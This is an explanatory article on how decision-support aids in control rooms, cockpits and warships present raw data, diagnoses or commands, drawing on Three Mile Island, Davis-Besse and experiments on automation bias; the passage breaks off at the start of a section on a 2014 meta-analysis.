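# Raw Data, Interpreted Information and Explanations in Decision-Support Systems

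## What are raw data, interpreted information and explanations?

A decision-support system is equipment or software that helps a person make a decision by collecting, processing and presenting relevant information. Power station control rooms, cockpits, warships and hospital wards all have such systems. The operator is the person who uses the system and is responsible for the decision, such as a pilot, a naval officer, a clinician or someone who runs a plant. The system is often called an "aid".

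A decision-support system can give its operator measurements, an interpretation of those measurements, or advice on what to do. It can also give reasons with any of these. Engineers and psychologists have argued for decades about which of the three a system should provide and whether it should include reasons.

### From two gauges to a recommendation

Some nuclear reactors use water under high pressure to carry heat away from the core. The pressure keeps the water liquid at temperatures far above its normal boiling point. In an illustrative example that leaves out most of what a real control room shows, two instruments read 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and 550°F.

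These readings are raw data: individual measurements, with little processing beyond what the instrument itself does. An operator cannot tell from either one alone whether anything is wrong. To find out, the operator needs a steam table, which lists the temperature at which water boils at each pressure. The Macomb Group's *Saturated Steam* lists a boiling point of 546°F for a gauge reading of 1,000 psi. The coolant is 4 degrees hotter than that, so it is boiling. This is a problem for a reactor because steam pockets can interfere with the flow of water that cools the core.

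The coolant is boiling either because it got hotter or because the pressure fell. Suppose that an hour earlier the gauge read 2,250 psi and the temperature was the same. Engineering ToolBox's *Saturated Steam Properties* gives a boiling point of 654°F at that pressure, so the coolant was then 104 degrees below boiling. The pressure has since dropped by more than half while the temperature has not changed, so the probable diagnosis is a leak. A fault in the equipment that regulates the pressure could produce the same readings.

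The recommendation that follows is to keep emergency cooling on, so that its pumps continue to force extra water into the system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) set a real rule of this kind. The US regulator issued it days after the accident at Three Mile Island, where the coolant was at about 1,015 psi and 550°F for a time. The bulletin required one manufacturer's plants to keep high-pressure injection running, once low pressure had triggered it, until one of two conditions was met. The first was that both low-pressure pumps were delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes. The second was that the high-pressure pumps had run for 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50 degrees below its boiling point. At 1,000 psi, that means 496°F or lower, so the coolant in the example is 54 degrees too hot.

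Everything after the two gauge readings is interpreted information, meaning anything that a system derives from data, such as a computed quantity, a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommendation. The line between data and information is not sharp, because even "raw" readings depend on conversions and conventions. The thermometer here converts an electrical signal into degrees. The pressure gauge leaves out atmospheric pressure. The Copper Development Association's *Thermodynamic Properties* gives gauge pressure as absolute pressure minus 14.7 psi, so an instrument that measured absolute pressure would read about 1,015 psi for the same water. An operator who mistook the 1,000 for an absolute figure would look up a boiling point of about 545°F instead of 546°F, a harmless error in this case.

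Data and information are points on a scale, and each step along it saves the operator some work but adds assumptions that could be wrong. The boiling point rests on settled physics. The conclusion that the coolant is boiling also depends on the thermometer being accurate to within 4 degrees; if it reads 5 degrees high, the water is at 545°F, just below boiling. The diagnosis of a leak also depends on a theory of how the plant loses pressure. The recommendation further depends on a judgement about whether it is worse to pump in water that the reactor does not need or to withhold water that it does.

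### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents the model that engineers usually use to describe exactly how much of this work a machine does. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can then decide separately for each stage whether to automate it and how far.

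In the coolant example, the acquiring stage consists of reading the pressure and temperature. The analysis stage includes consulting the steam table, concluding that the water is boiling and diagnosing a leak. Selecting a decision means choosing to continue emergency cooling, and carrying it out means running the pumps. The analysis stage is coarse because it combines a subtraction any operator could do with a diagnosis that might be wrong. But the model clearly separates the diagnosis from the recommendation, and much of the later argument is about that distinction.

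A system can automate some stages more than others. A plant can automate the carrying out of actions, with pumps that start by themselves when the pressure drops, and still leave the operator to compare two gauges with a printed steam table. Another plant might compute the diagnosis but leave the operator to work every switch. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes human activity and does not just replace it, so the choice of what to automate needs care. When a screen displays a diagnosis, an operator who used to work out what was happening from two gauges must instead decide whether to believe the diagnosis, which calls for different evidence.

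### Status displays and command displays

A status display shows the operator the situation. In the example, it might read "coolant boiling" or "probable leak". A command display shows the operator what to do, such as "keep emergency cooling on". In terms of the four stages, a status display presents the results of acquiring and analysing information, and a command display presents a selected decision.

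The terms "command" and "status" come from aircraft research, where Andre and Wickens (1992) used them for levels of support in *Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems*. The US Navy adopted them for a programme on tactical decisions under stress. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the resulting prototype, built for the two officers who decide whether a warship should fire on an approaching contact. One of its panels lists a contact's bearing, range, speed and altitude next to the prototype's own assessment, threat or non-threat. All of this counts as status, even though "threat" is a heavily interpreted word, so a status display is not the same as a display of raw data.

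The naval definition differs from the one above in one respect. For Hutchins and colleagues, a command display gives an instruction *without* the reasons for it, while a status display includes the "why". Their definition therefore combines two choices that a designer can make separately: whether the aid presents a situation or an action, and whether it gives reasons. If people do better with the status display, a comparison of the two can't show whether they were helped by the description of the situation or by the reasons, which might have helped just as much if attached to a command.

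The "response manager" in the Navy's prototype displays both commands and the reasons for them. It lists the actions that the ship's standing orders call for, such as jamming the contact's radar, and draws each one as a bar on a scale of distance. The ends of the bar mark the earliest and latest points at which the action would work, and a moving pointer marks where the contact is now. The name on the bar is the command, and the pointer gives the reason for it by showing that the contact has come within the range where jamming would be effective. Hutchins and colleagues call this panel an integrated command and status display.

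### Explanation as a separate choice

An explanation is an account, which the aid gives to the operator, of why it reached its conclusion. It can accompany any kind of interpreted information, and a designer can leave it out of any kind. In the coolant example the combinations look like this:

| What the aid presents | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | Probable leak. | Probable leak: pressure has fallen from 2,250 to 1,000 psi in an hour and the temperature has not changed. |
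| A recommendation | Keep emergency cooling on. | Keep emergency cooling on: the coolant is boiling and water is probably escaping. |

People tend to overlook the top left cell, a bare diagnosis such as "probable leak". Unlike an order, it leaves the decision to the operator, but it is no easier to check. Suppose engineers had trained a statistical model on records of past faults, and it reduced hundreds of sensor readings to that one phrase. The operator would be free to choose an action but would have no way of judging whether the diagnosis was right.

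A fuller explanation of the recommendation might read as follows:

> Keep emergency cooling on. The coolant is at 550°F. Water boils at 546°F at the present pressure of 1,000 psi, so the coolant is turning to steam. Pressure has fallen from 2,250 psi in the past hour while the temperature has stayed the same, which points to a leak, although a fault in pressure control could look similar. If the pumps stop now, the water level may drop and uncover the fuel. This advice will change once the pumps have run for 20 minutes and the coolant is at 496°F or below.

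An operator can check nearly every statement in this reasoning against the gauges, a table of boiling points and the pressure recorder. If a colleague reports that the thermometer has been reading high all week, the operator can also see that this casts doubt on the claim that the coolant is boiling, but not on the drop in pressure.

Access to raw data differs from an explanation, although designers often provide both. Naval officers who tried early versions of the Navy prototype wanted to see the raw data when deciding whether to engage, and the designers made those data available on request for every contact. An officer can use the data to form a second opinion, but can't tell from them which readings the aid used, how it weighed them or what it assumed. An officer who disagrees with the aid and has only the data knows that one of the two is wrong, but not where their assessments diverged.

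### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Researchers judge an aid largely by what its operators do with its output, and to do this they distinguish trust from reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output. The two often go together, but an operator may trust an aid and have no time to consult it, or distrust it and follow it anyway because the workload leaves no alternative. Survey answers about how much people trust a system are therefore an uncertain guide to how they will use it.

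Overreliance is following the aid when it is wrong, as when the operator shuts off the pumps because the aid wrongly reports that the leak has stopped. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting the aid when it is right, as when the operator shuts off the pumps despite correct advice to keep them running. Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Whether a high or low rate of agreement with an aid is good therefore depends on how often the aid was right.

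Automation bias is a tendency to over-rely on automation. This is the short definition used in *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of the problem in medicine. An older definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, adds that people use the aid's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It also distinguishes errors of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong instruction or announcement, from errors of omission, in which the aid does not report a problem and the operator, who has stopped looking, misses it. For example, it is an omission error if the leak alarm fails and nobody checks the pressure gauge. Explanations cannot prevent this error because there is no advice to explain.

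The term also appears in European law. The EU's AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, refers to a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Read literally, that includes unthinking reliance on an aid that happens to be right.

### The two disputes

Designers disagree about how far the machine should interpret data. Those who favour more interpretation point to the operator's limits. Hutchins and colleagues note that earlier naval systems made officers remember a contact's previous speed and altitude and compare them with current ones, and that short-term memory gets worse under stress, which is when officers need it. A machine can make the comparison instantly. Other designers reply that an operator who receives only the conclusion has to work backwards to check whether it fits the facts, and may not manage this in time, or may not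 try. The right choice depends largely on how often the machine's interpretation is wrong and whether the operator has a realistic chance of noticing.

Plant designers have had this argument about alarms and gauges, with particular urgency after Three Mile Island, where standard readings suggested that the reactor was overfilling while it was losing coolant (EPRI Journal, 1980). Aviation researchers have had the same argument about cockpit aids, and the military about threat assessment. The positions do not divide neatly by profession. The naval prototype interprets data to the point of using the word "threat", but its designers still insisted on keeping the raw numbers available.

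The other dispute is about whether an operator can judge advice without knowing the reasons for it. Hutchins and colleagues hold that for decisions as grave as firing a missile, officers must be able to verify the recommended action. Doctors have a similar need, since they are still responsible for what they prescribe on a computer's advice, and Goddard and colleagues warn that clinical aids can introduce new errors even where they improve performance overall. One objection to providing reasons is that they take time to read, which an operator with a minute to act may not have. Another is that a fluent explanation might make wrong advice more convincing, and so increase the overreliance it was supposed to prevent. Argument alone can't settle whether this happens, because it depends on how people behave.

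## What happens when operators get data and must interpret them alone?

The simplest argument for giving operators raw data is that they can compute a summary from the data but cannot recover the data from a summary. An operator who reasons perfectly should therefore do at least as well with the data as with the summary, and sometimes better.

### Why an ideal operator prefers the data

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). He used "experiment" to mean any source of evidence about an unknown state of the world, such as a gauge. Suppose someone could produce source B from source A by doing a calculation or adding random noise, without observing the world again. A decision-maker who makes the best use of the evidence then does at least as well on average with A as with B, whatever the stakes and whatever they believed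 beforehand. This is because someone who has A can always generate B and do what they would have done with B.

For example, suppose that a plant has two gauges and a warning lamp that lights when either gauge reads high. Over 100 occasions when the lamp was lit, the record is as follows:

| Gauges | Occasions | Real faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Only A high | 30 | 24 | 6 |
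| Only B high | 30 | 6 | 24 |

An operator who sees only the lamp knows that 66 of the 100 occasions are real faults. If a missed fault and a needless shutdown are equally bad, the best policy is to shut down every time, which is wrong 34 times. An operator who sees the gauges can reduce the errors to 16 by shutting down except when B alone is high.

Now suppose that missing a fault is five times as bad as a needless shutdown. When B alone is high, carrying on leads to a loss of 30 units (six missed faults at five units each), and shutting down leads to a loss of 24. The operator with the gauges should shut down every time too, so the extra data no longer change any decision. This is consistent with Blackwell's result, which guarantees only that extra data do no harm.

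The result assumes that reading and combining the data takes no time or effort, and that the operator knows how the readings relate to faults. Real operators have limited attention and memory, and may have a minute or two to consult hundreds of instruments. They may also misunderstand the readings. An operator who confused the reliable gauge, A, with the unreliable one, B, would carry on when only A was high and shut down when only B was high. That operator would be wrong 52 times, more often than one who obeyed the lamp.

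Blackwell's theorem also compares data with a summary of those same data. An aid that contains a steam table, or the record of faults above, adds knowledge that is not in the readings. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an operator without that knowledge to do better than the aid.

Traditional control rooms give operators some help with interpretation. *Advanced Information Systems Design*, a review published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2000, describes them as "one sensor - one indicator" designs. Each instrument has a fixed place on a large panel, so an experienced operator can scan the panel quickly and recognise a familiar pattern. This works less well when the pattern is unfamiliar or closely resembles a familiar one with a different cause.

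### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The generators remove heat from the reactor's coolant, so the coolant became hotter and expanded. This raised the pressure in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that normally holds water with steam above it. When the pressure reached 2,255 psi, 100 psi above normal, a relief valve at the top of the tank opened, as it was meant to. The reactor shut itself down seconds later and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

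The operators could see that the pressure was falling and the water level in the pressuriser was rising, but no instrument measured how much water was in the reactor itself. They had to infer it from the pressuriser, and ordinarily a full pressuriser means a full system. In this case, water was rushing towards the open valve at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere was pushing more water into it, so its level rose while the system as a whole was emptying.

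The operators had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure without its cushion of steam. High-pressure injection, the emergency supply of water, had started automatically about two minutes into the accident. A few minutes later the operators turned off one of its pumps and cut back the flow from the other. The water level in the reactor eventually fell below the top of the fuel, and about half of the core melted.

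There was evidence against the operators' interpretation, but each piece took some work to find or had an innocent explanation. The pressure and temperature together implied that the coolant was boiling, as in the coolant example, but seeing this required a steam table. The pipe from the relief valve was hot, but a small leak had kept it hot for weeks. The tank that collected water from the valve was filling and its pressure was rising, but its gauges were on the back of the control panel, out of the operators' sight.

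More than 100 alarms also went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Many of the lights meant little even in normal operation, when, a shift supervisor testified, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told investigators that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

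Pressure and level were moving in opposite directions, and an ideal operator would have noticed this and asked what could cause both. The people in the room had an explanation for the level and treated the pressure as a separate problem. The leak continued until a supervisor who had just arrived from another shift had a backup valve closed, about two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began.

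### What the relief-valve light measured

One indicator on the panel seemed to rule out the correct diagnosis. A light for the relief valve came on when the control system sent the valve an electrical signal to open, and went out when the signal stopped. The valve was supposed to close when the signal stopped. When the light went out on the morning of the accident, the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

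The light measured the signal to the valve, although it looks like raw data about the valve's position because the bulb was simply on or off and no computer had processed anything. Inferring the position from the signal requires assuming that the valve responded. That assumption is wrong when the valve has failed, which is when an operator most needs to know its position.

So an indicator can contain an interpretation even if it is only a wire and a bulb. The interpretation may be in the label or in what operators have learned to read into it, which makes it easy to miss. An operator who sees "probable leak" on a screen knows that something has drawn a conclusion, but an unlit bulb marked with a valve's name doesn't show that any interpretation is involved. A sensor on the valve's stem would also have required some inference, since sensors stick and wires break, but it would have removed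 the assumption that mattered here.

A designer can check for this by asking what an indicator would show if the equipment it describes had failed. The NRC later included this kind of check in its reviews of new displays. Its *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), a plan for the agency's reviewers, tells inspectors visiting a plant to check whether the displayed data reflect the signal from the sensor that measures the variable.

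### Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a similar event happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that a false signal cut off the water to one steam generator. The relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. Within six minutes the coolant had reached its boiling point, and the pressuriser level rose to its maximum. Another NRC account says the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes.

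The operators made the same first mistake of turning off high-pressure injection. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014) that five licensed operators either turned it off or went along with the decision, and none objected. Derivan then realised that the relief valve was open, and the crew closed the backup valve. This happened about 25 minutes into the event according to the NRC record, although an introduction to Derivan's account suggests about 20.

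Davis-Besse is evidence that operators can find such a fault from the instruments in front of them. How the two crews compare is less clear, because Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power and Three Mile Island at nearly full power. Davis-Besse therefore had much less leftover heat to remove, so its crew had more room for error and also noticed the fault sooner.

Derivan blames the training for what happened at both plants. The manufacturer had taught operators about leaks from the water-filled parts of the system, which lower both the pressure and the water level in the pressuriser. It had not correctly analysed a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressuriser, which lowers the pressure but raises the level. The rule against overfilling the pressuriser was so strict that an operator could fail the manufacturer's certification test for breaking it.

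An exchange of memos inside Babcock & Wilcox supports him. On 1 November 1977 an employee named Kelly wrote that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped high-pressure injection without regard to the pressure, and suggested guidelines. Nine days later a colleague named Walters replied that the operators had responded correctly given their training. He assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a loss of coolant. The crew at Three Mile Island never received a warning.

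Derivan has a stake in this argument, since he made the same mistake himself. He also suggests that the official investigators avoided blaming the manufacturer partly because they expected a lawsuit, though he admits that this is speculation. But the Walters memo dates from before the Three Mile Island accident, so it was not written to account for the meltdown. By Derivan's count, about a dozen operators at the two plants made the same choice, which is hard to explain by individual carelessness. He accepts that they made errors but argues that those errors followed from what the manufacturer had taught them.

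If he is right, more data would not have been enough. Like someone who trusts the wrong gauge in the earlier example, the operators had learned to trust the level over the pressure, but in this case the pressure was the better guide.

A machine that interpreted the data might not have helped either. If Babcock & Wilcox had built a diagnostic computer in 1978, its programmers would probably have relied on the same theory of leaks as the company's instructors. The computer might have displayed "system overfilling", making the operators even more confident that they should turn off the pumps. A much simpler computer that only compared the coolant's temperature with its boiling point would have shown that the coolant was boiling, whatever the programmers believed about leaks. Designers therefore have to judge which interpretations rest on knowledge secure enough to build into a display.

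### The safety parameter display system

After the accident, the NRC required a new display in every control room, the safety parameter display system. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* describes it as a detection aid that gives operators an integrated overview of the important plant measurements. The display had to be close to the operators, always on and easy to take in. At a minimum, it had to show information on five safety functions, the conditions that keep a reactor's fuel intact and its radioactivity contained. The table below phrases each function from the NRC review plan as a question and applies it to the first half hour at Three Mile Island.

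| Safety function | Question for the operator | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity control | Has the chain reaction stopped? | Yes, within seconds |
| Core cooling and heat removal | Is heat leaving the core as it should? | No, the coolant was starting to boil |
| Coolant system integrity | Is the coolant staying in the system? | No, it was escaping through the relief valve |
| Radioactivity control | Is radioactive material staying where it belongs? | Largely; the sharp rise in radiation came later |
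| Containment conditions | Is the building around the reactor in a normal state? | No, its temperature and pressure were rising |

These questions matter whatever has gone wrong. An operator can see that the core is losing its cooling, and start restoring it, without knowing whether a valve has stuck or a pipe has broken. The display could therefore have been useful at both plants, where nobody had analysed the accident properly.

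The NRC left each plant to choose the measurements for each function. For core cooling, a plant might show the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point, so operators no longer need a steam table. The system also has to check that its data are valid, for instance by comparing sensors that measure the same thing. It can mark a reading as abnormal when it crosses a limit. All of this is interpretation, but most of it is arithmetic on readings the operator can also find elsewhere on the panel.

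The operator still has to decide what is wrong and what to do about it. The NRC plan treats help with diagnosis as a "secondary function" and excludes it from this review. It also requires the display to be electrically isolated from the plant's safety systems so that a fault in the display cannot interfere with them. In the four-stage model, the display automates collecting information and the safer part of analyzing it, and leaves the rest to people. At Three Mile Island, the display could have shown the crew that the coolant was boiling, but they would still have had to find the open valve and override their training about the pumps.

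NRC staff examined the system at 57 reactor units, and a large percentage of the designs did not initially meet the requirements, according to the NRC's summary of its post-accident programme. The agency had written those requirements in general terms to give plants flexibility. In 1989 it sent the plants a report with examples of designs it had accepted and features it had rejected, along with its reasons. The staff's review checked whether the displays complied with the rules, so it can't show whether operators made better decisions with them.

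The NRC also considered a more ambitious aid called a disturbance analysis system, which would spot a developing fault, diagnose it and suggest possible solutions. The agency estimated that equipping 134 plants and running the systems for their lifetimes would cost industry about $360 million but could save $870 million in replacement power by preventing shutdowns. The analysis assumed that the aid would reduce operator errors by 2%, that operators could respond to 80% of the relevant disturbances, and that a quarter of those responses would prevent a shutdown. The agency acknowledged that the benefits were extremely hard to quantify. Its estimate shows why a diagnostic aid was attractive, but because it depends on these assumptions about people, it is weak evidence that one would have worked.

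### Why filtering the data is risky

A safety parameter display shows only a few of the many measurements in a control room. An obvious next step is to have a computer filter out the unimportant measurements among the rest. David Woods, Emily Patterson and Emilie Roth, who study how people work with complex systems, examined this idea in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (2002).

Woods and colleagues think the main difficulty in data overload is working out which data are significant, because an item's significance depends on its context. The context includes the other data, the goals of the person looking at them and what that person expected to see. A filter has to apply a rule that someone wrote in advance, often without knowing what the context would be. Woods and colleagues argue that designers often misdiagnose overload as only clutter, which showing fewer items would cure, or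 only a shortage of time, which a machine could relieve by doing some of the reading.

At Three Mile Island, a high pressuriser level was reassuring at normal pressure but a warning at half that pressure, so no rule based on the level alone could classify it correctly. The hot pipe is a harder case. An engineer trying to reduce nuisance alarms in early 1979 would have had good reason to silence that one, since the pipe had been hot for weeks without consequence, but on the morning of the accident it was one of the best clues that the valve was open. The absence of a change can also matter, such as when pressure does not recover after a valve has supposedly closed, and a filter that detects only events will not report it.

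The five safety functions avoid much of this difficulty because they are relevant in almost any accident. Diagnosis has no such fixed list, since the readings that identify a stuck valve differ from those that identify a broken pipe. A computer that selects the relevant readings therefore does part of the diagnosis, even if it displays only raw numbers. The operator sees accurate data and may not realise that the selection affects which explanations they are likely to think of.

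According to the NRC review of 2000, processing raw data for computer displays can make the data more immediately meaningful, but the designer then has to anticipate what operators will need. If the designer gets this wrong, the display may lead operators to take improper actions or omit necessary ones. Showing everything doesn't solve the problem, because the display networks in some plants contain hundreds or even thousands of pages, and operators can't see a reading on a page they haven't opened.

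None of this justifies leaving operators with 100 unsorted alarms. Woods and colleagues favour organising data so that people can see how the data relate and shift their attention as the situation changes. Later work on graphical displays develops this approach. A more modest measure is to rank alarms instead of deleting them, so that an alarm wrongly judged irrelevant stays on the list, only lower down. Operators still need a reason to look for it. At Three Mile Island, the gauges for the tank collecting the lost coolant worked throughout the accident, but they were on the other side of the panel, a short walk away.

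## Is it safer to tell operators the situation or the action to take?

Operators who face 100 unsorted alarms need some help interpreting them. A decision aid can describe the situation with a status display, such as "probable leak", or tell operators what to do with a command display, such as "keep emergency cooling on". Experiments since 1990 have mostly found that commands help at least as much as status information when the aid is right, and several have found that commands do more harm than status information when it is wrong. But there are exceptions to these findings, and one of the most important safety aids in aviation gives commands without reasons.

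### Why a wrong command is harder to catch

Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, in either the wing or the tailplane (the small horizontal surface at the back). The recoveries are nearly opposite. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. After a tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back on the controls and retract the flaps. Using the wrong recovery makes the stall worse.

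Pilots can sometimes feel which surface is stalling, because a stalling wing tends to shake the whole aircraft and a stalling tailplane tends to shake the control column. If a status display shows "tailplane icing", the pilot can check that directly against what the column is doing. If a command display shows "pull back", the pilot first has to work out which condition calls for pulling back, which takes time and attention when the pilot has little of either.

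Working backwards from a command may also fail to identify a single situation, because several situations can call for the same action. "Keep emergency cooling on" is the right command for both a stuck valve and a broken pipe. To check the command, an operator has to think of each situation that would justify it and look for signs of any of them.

A command can be right even when nobody knows which of the possible situations is the real one. The rule on emergency pumps that the US regulator issued after Three Mile Island applied no matter where the water was escaping, so an operator could follow it without finding the leak. A status display would have to show either a single diagnosis or something less specific, such as "losing coolant".

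Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, suggest another reason why wrong commands do more damage. An operator who receives only information still has to evaluate each possible action. An operator who receives a decision may stop doing this, and may not think of any action that the aid left out. On this account operators don't try to check the command, whereas on the first account they try but find it too slow or difficult. More time would help operators who try to check, but not necessarily those who don't.

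### Identifying aircraft and recovering from ice

In an early comparison, *Status or recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury divided 32 people into four groups and had them identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. One group worked without an aid. The others received status information about the aircraft, a recommendation about how to identify it, or both. The aid was sometimes wrong.

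When the aid was right, the three groups that had it did better than the group without it, and about as well as each other. When it was wrong, performance suffered least among people who had only status information. Adding status information to the recommendation did not remove the harm, apparently because people who had a recommendation had less reason to use the status information.

In this task, the identification was itself the decision people had to make, so the experiment shows the danger of giving people the answer to the question they are deciding. The same words might count as status for an officer who is deciding whether to fire, and the Navy prototype described earlier treats a very similar judgement, "threat" or "non-threat", as status.

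Andre and Wickens found less consistent support for status displays in their 1992 work on aircraft displays. Participants' verbal reports showed an advantage, but not all of the results did.

In the best-known experiment, Sarter and Schroeder (2001, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the ice began to form and whether the autopilot was on.

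Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. With inaccurate information, both groups did worse than pilots who had no aid. The loss was particularly large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes most of the loss to pilots who followed the aid although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. It also describes the command display as giving the icing condition along with the recommended response. If that is correct, the result agrees with Crocoll and Coury's, because the status information again did not cancel the effect of a wrong command.

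Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid, and no real aid is perfect. In the experiment, wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information, though the size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only nine pilots. A designer also needs to know how often each kind of error will occur and how much a correct command helps.

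### Choosing targets with an unreliable aid

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied both the kind of advice and how often it was right. Their participants looked at a map of a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the four aids:

| Type of aid | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with distances and similar facts |
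| Low decision support | All possible pairings, in order of priority |
| Medium decision support | The three best pairings |
| High decision support | The single best pairing |

The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. When they were right, decision support improved accuracy more than information did, and the benefit was greater the more the aid narrowed the choice. Decision support also shortened the time people took to choose a target. When the aids were wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three kinds of decision support but not with the information aid. Manzey and colleagues add that the drop was greatest when the aid gave one specific recommendation.

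A ranked list is a fairly mild form of command because it still shows every option. Yet even this reduced accuracy, which suggests that hiding the alternatives is only part of the problem. People seem to compare the other options less carefully once the aid has put one at the top.

The information aid, however, did not rank or recommend any of the options, so it was less likely to mislead. A status display that names one condition, such as tailplane icing, is much more definite. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, a status display of that kind made pilots perform worse than they would have with no aid. Part of the apparent advantage of status over commands may therefore come from comparing less definite aids with more definite ones.

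Wrong decision support did more damage when the aid was 80% reliable than when it was 60% reliable. Parasuraman and his co-authors explain this as a paradox of imperfect automation, in which people rely more on an aid that is usually right and so are less likely to notice when it is wrong. The 60% reliable aid was wrong twice as often, so this doesn't mean it was better overall.

The systems in these experiments were less reliable than the equipment people typically use at work. Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) tested a wider range of reliability. In their study, 24 people searched a display for targets using cues that were right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, so even the best cues failed one time in ten. Researchers need frequent failures to have enough to measure. Operators of a real system may go years without seeing one, and the results from the 80% condition suggest that this would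 leave them less prepared for it.

### Wrong status information, and evidence that people don't use

A status display is safer only if operators compare it with other evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people do this. Eighty students monitored gauges during a simulated flight task. Half had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right, and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

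When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action, those with the computer followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. The experiment shows that perfectly reliable evidence in plain view does not protect people who have stopped looking at it. However, the experiment did not compare showing status with giving commands.

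The 2012 experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that even looking may not be enough. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised the air supply of a simulated space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a blocked valve or a broken sensor, they had to identify it, order the right repair, and keep the system stable for the minute the repair took. The researchers divided them into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second received a diagnosis, the third a diagnosis and a list of actions, and the fourth a diagnosis and an aid that would carry out the actions once the student agreed.

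The students had passed a test on how to diagnose the faults, and the researchers had warned them to check the aid before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The results were as follows:

| What the aid provided | Average time to identify faults when the aid was right | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 (43%) |
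| Diagnosis and actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, actions and carrying them out | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between kinds of aid. It does show that a wrong status display can do serious harm. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly, compared with 8 of the 14 who received only a diagnosis.

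The results may differ from those of the icing experiment partly because all three groups here saw the same wrong diagnosis, and the listed actions followed from it. Even when its diagnosis is correct, an aid that gives commands can recommend a bad response. A status display can't make this error, and this experiment did not test for it.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Manzey and colleagues compared how long people spent on each reading. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. The researchers suggest that these students looked at the readings without taking them in. They considered the evidence for this inconclusive and ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to examine it. They concluded from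 the two experiments that people can make such errors because they check too little, see the contradiction but discount it, or look at the readings without noticing the contradiction.

This complicates the argument that a status display is easier to check. Comparing "blocked valve" with a flow reading is easy, but the operator still has to accept that the diagnosis might be wrong, and after 18 correct diagnoses many of the students apparently did not. In the second experiment, the aid's failures affected people more than good experiences with it did, which suggests that letting operators see an aid fail in training may work better than a verbal warning.

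### Pooling the experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. An aid counted as more automated if it automated a later stage of the task or did more of the work within a stage. A command display therefore ranked above a status display, and an aid that also carried out the command ranked above both.

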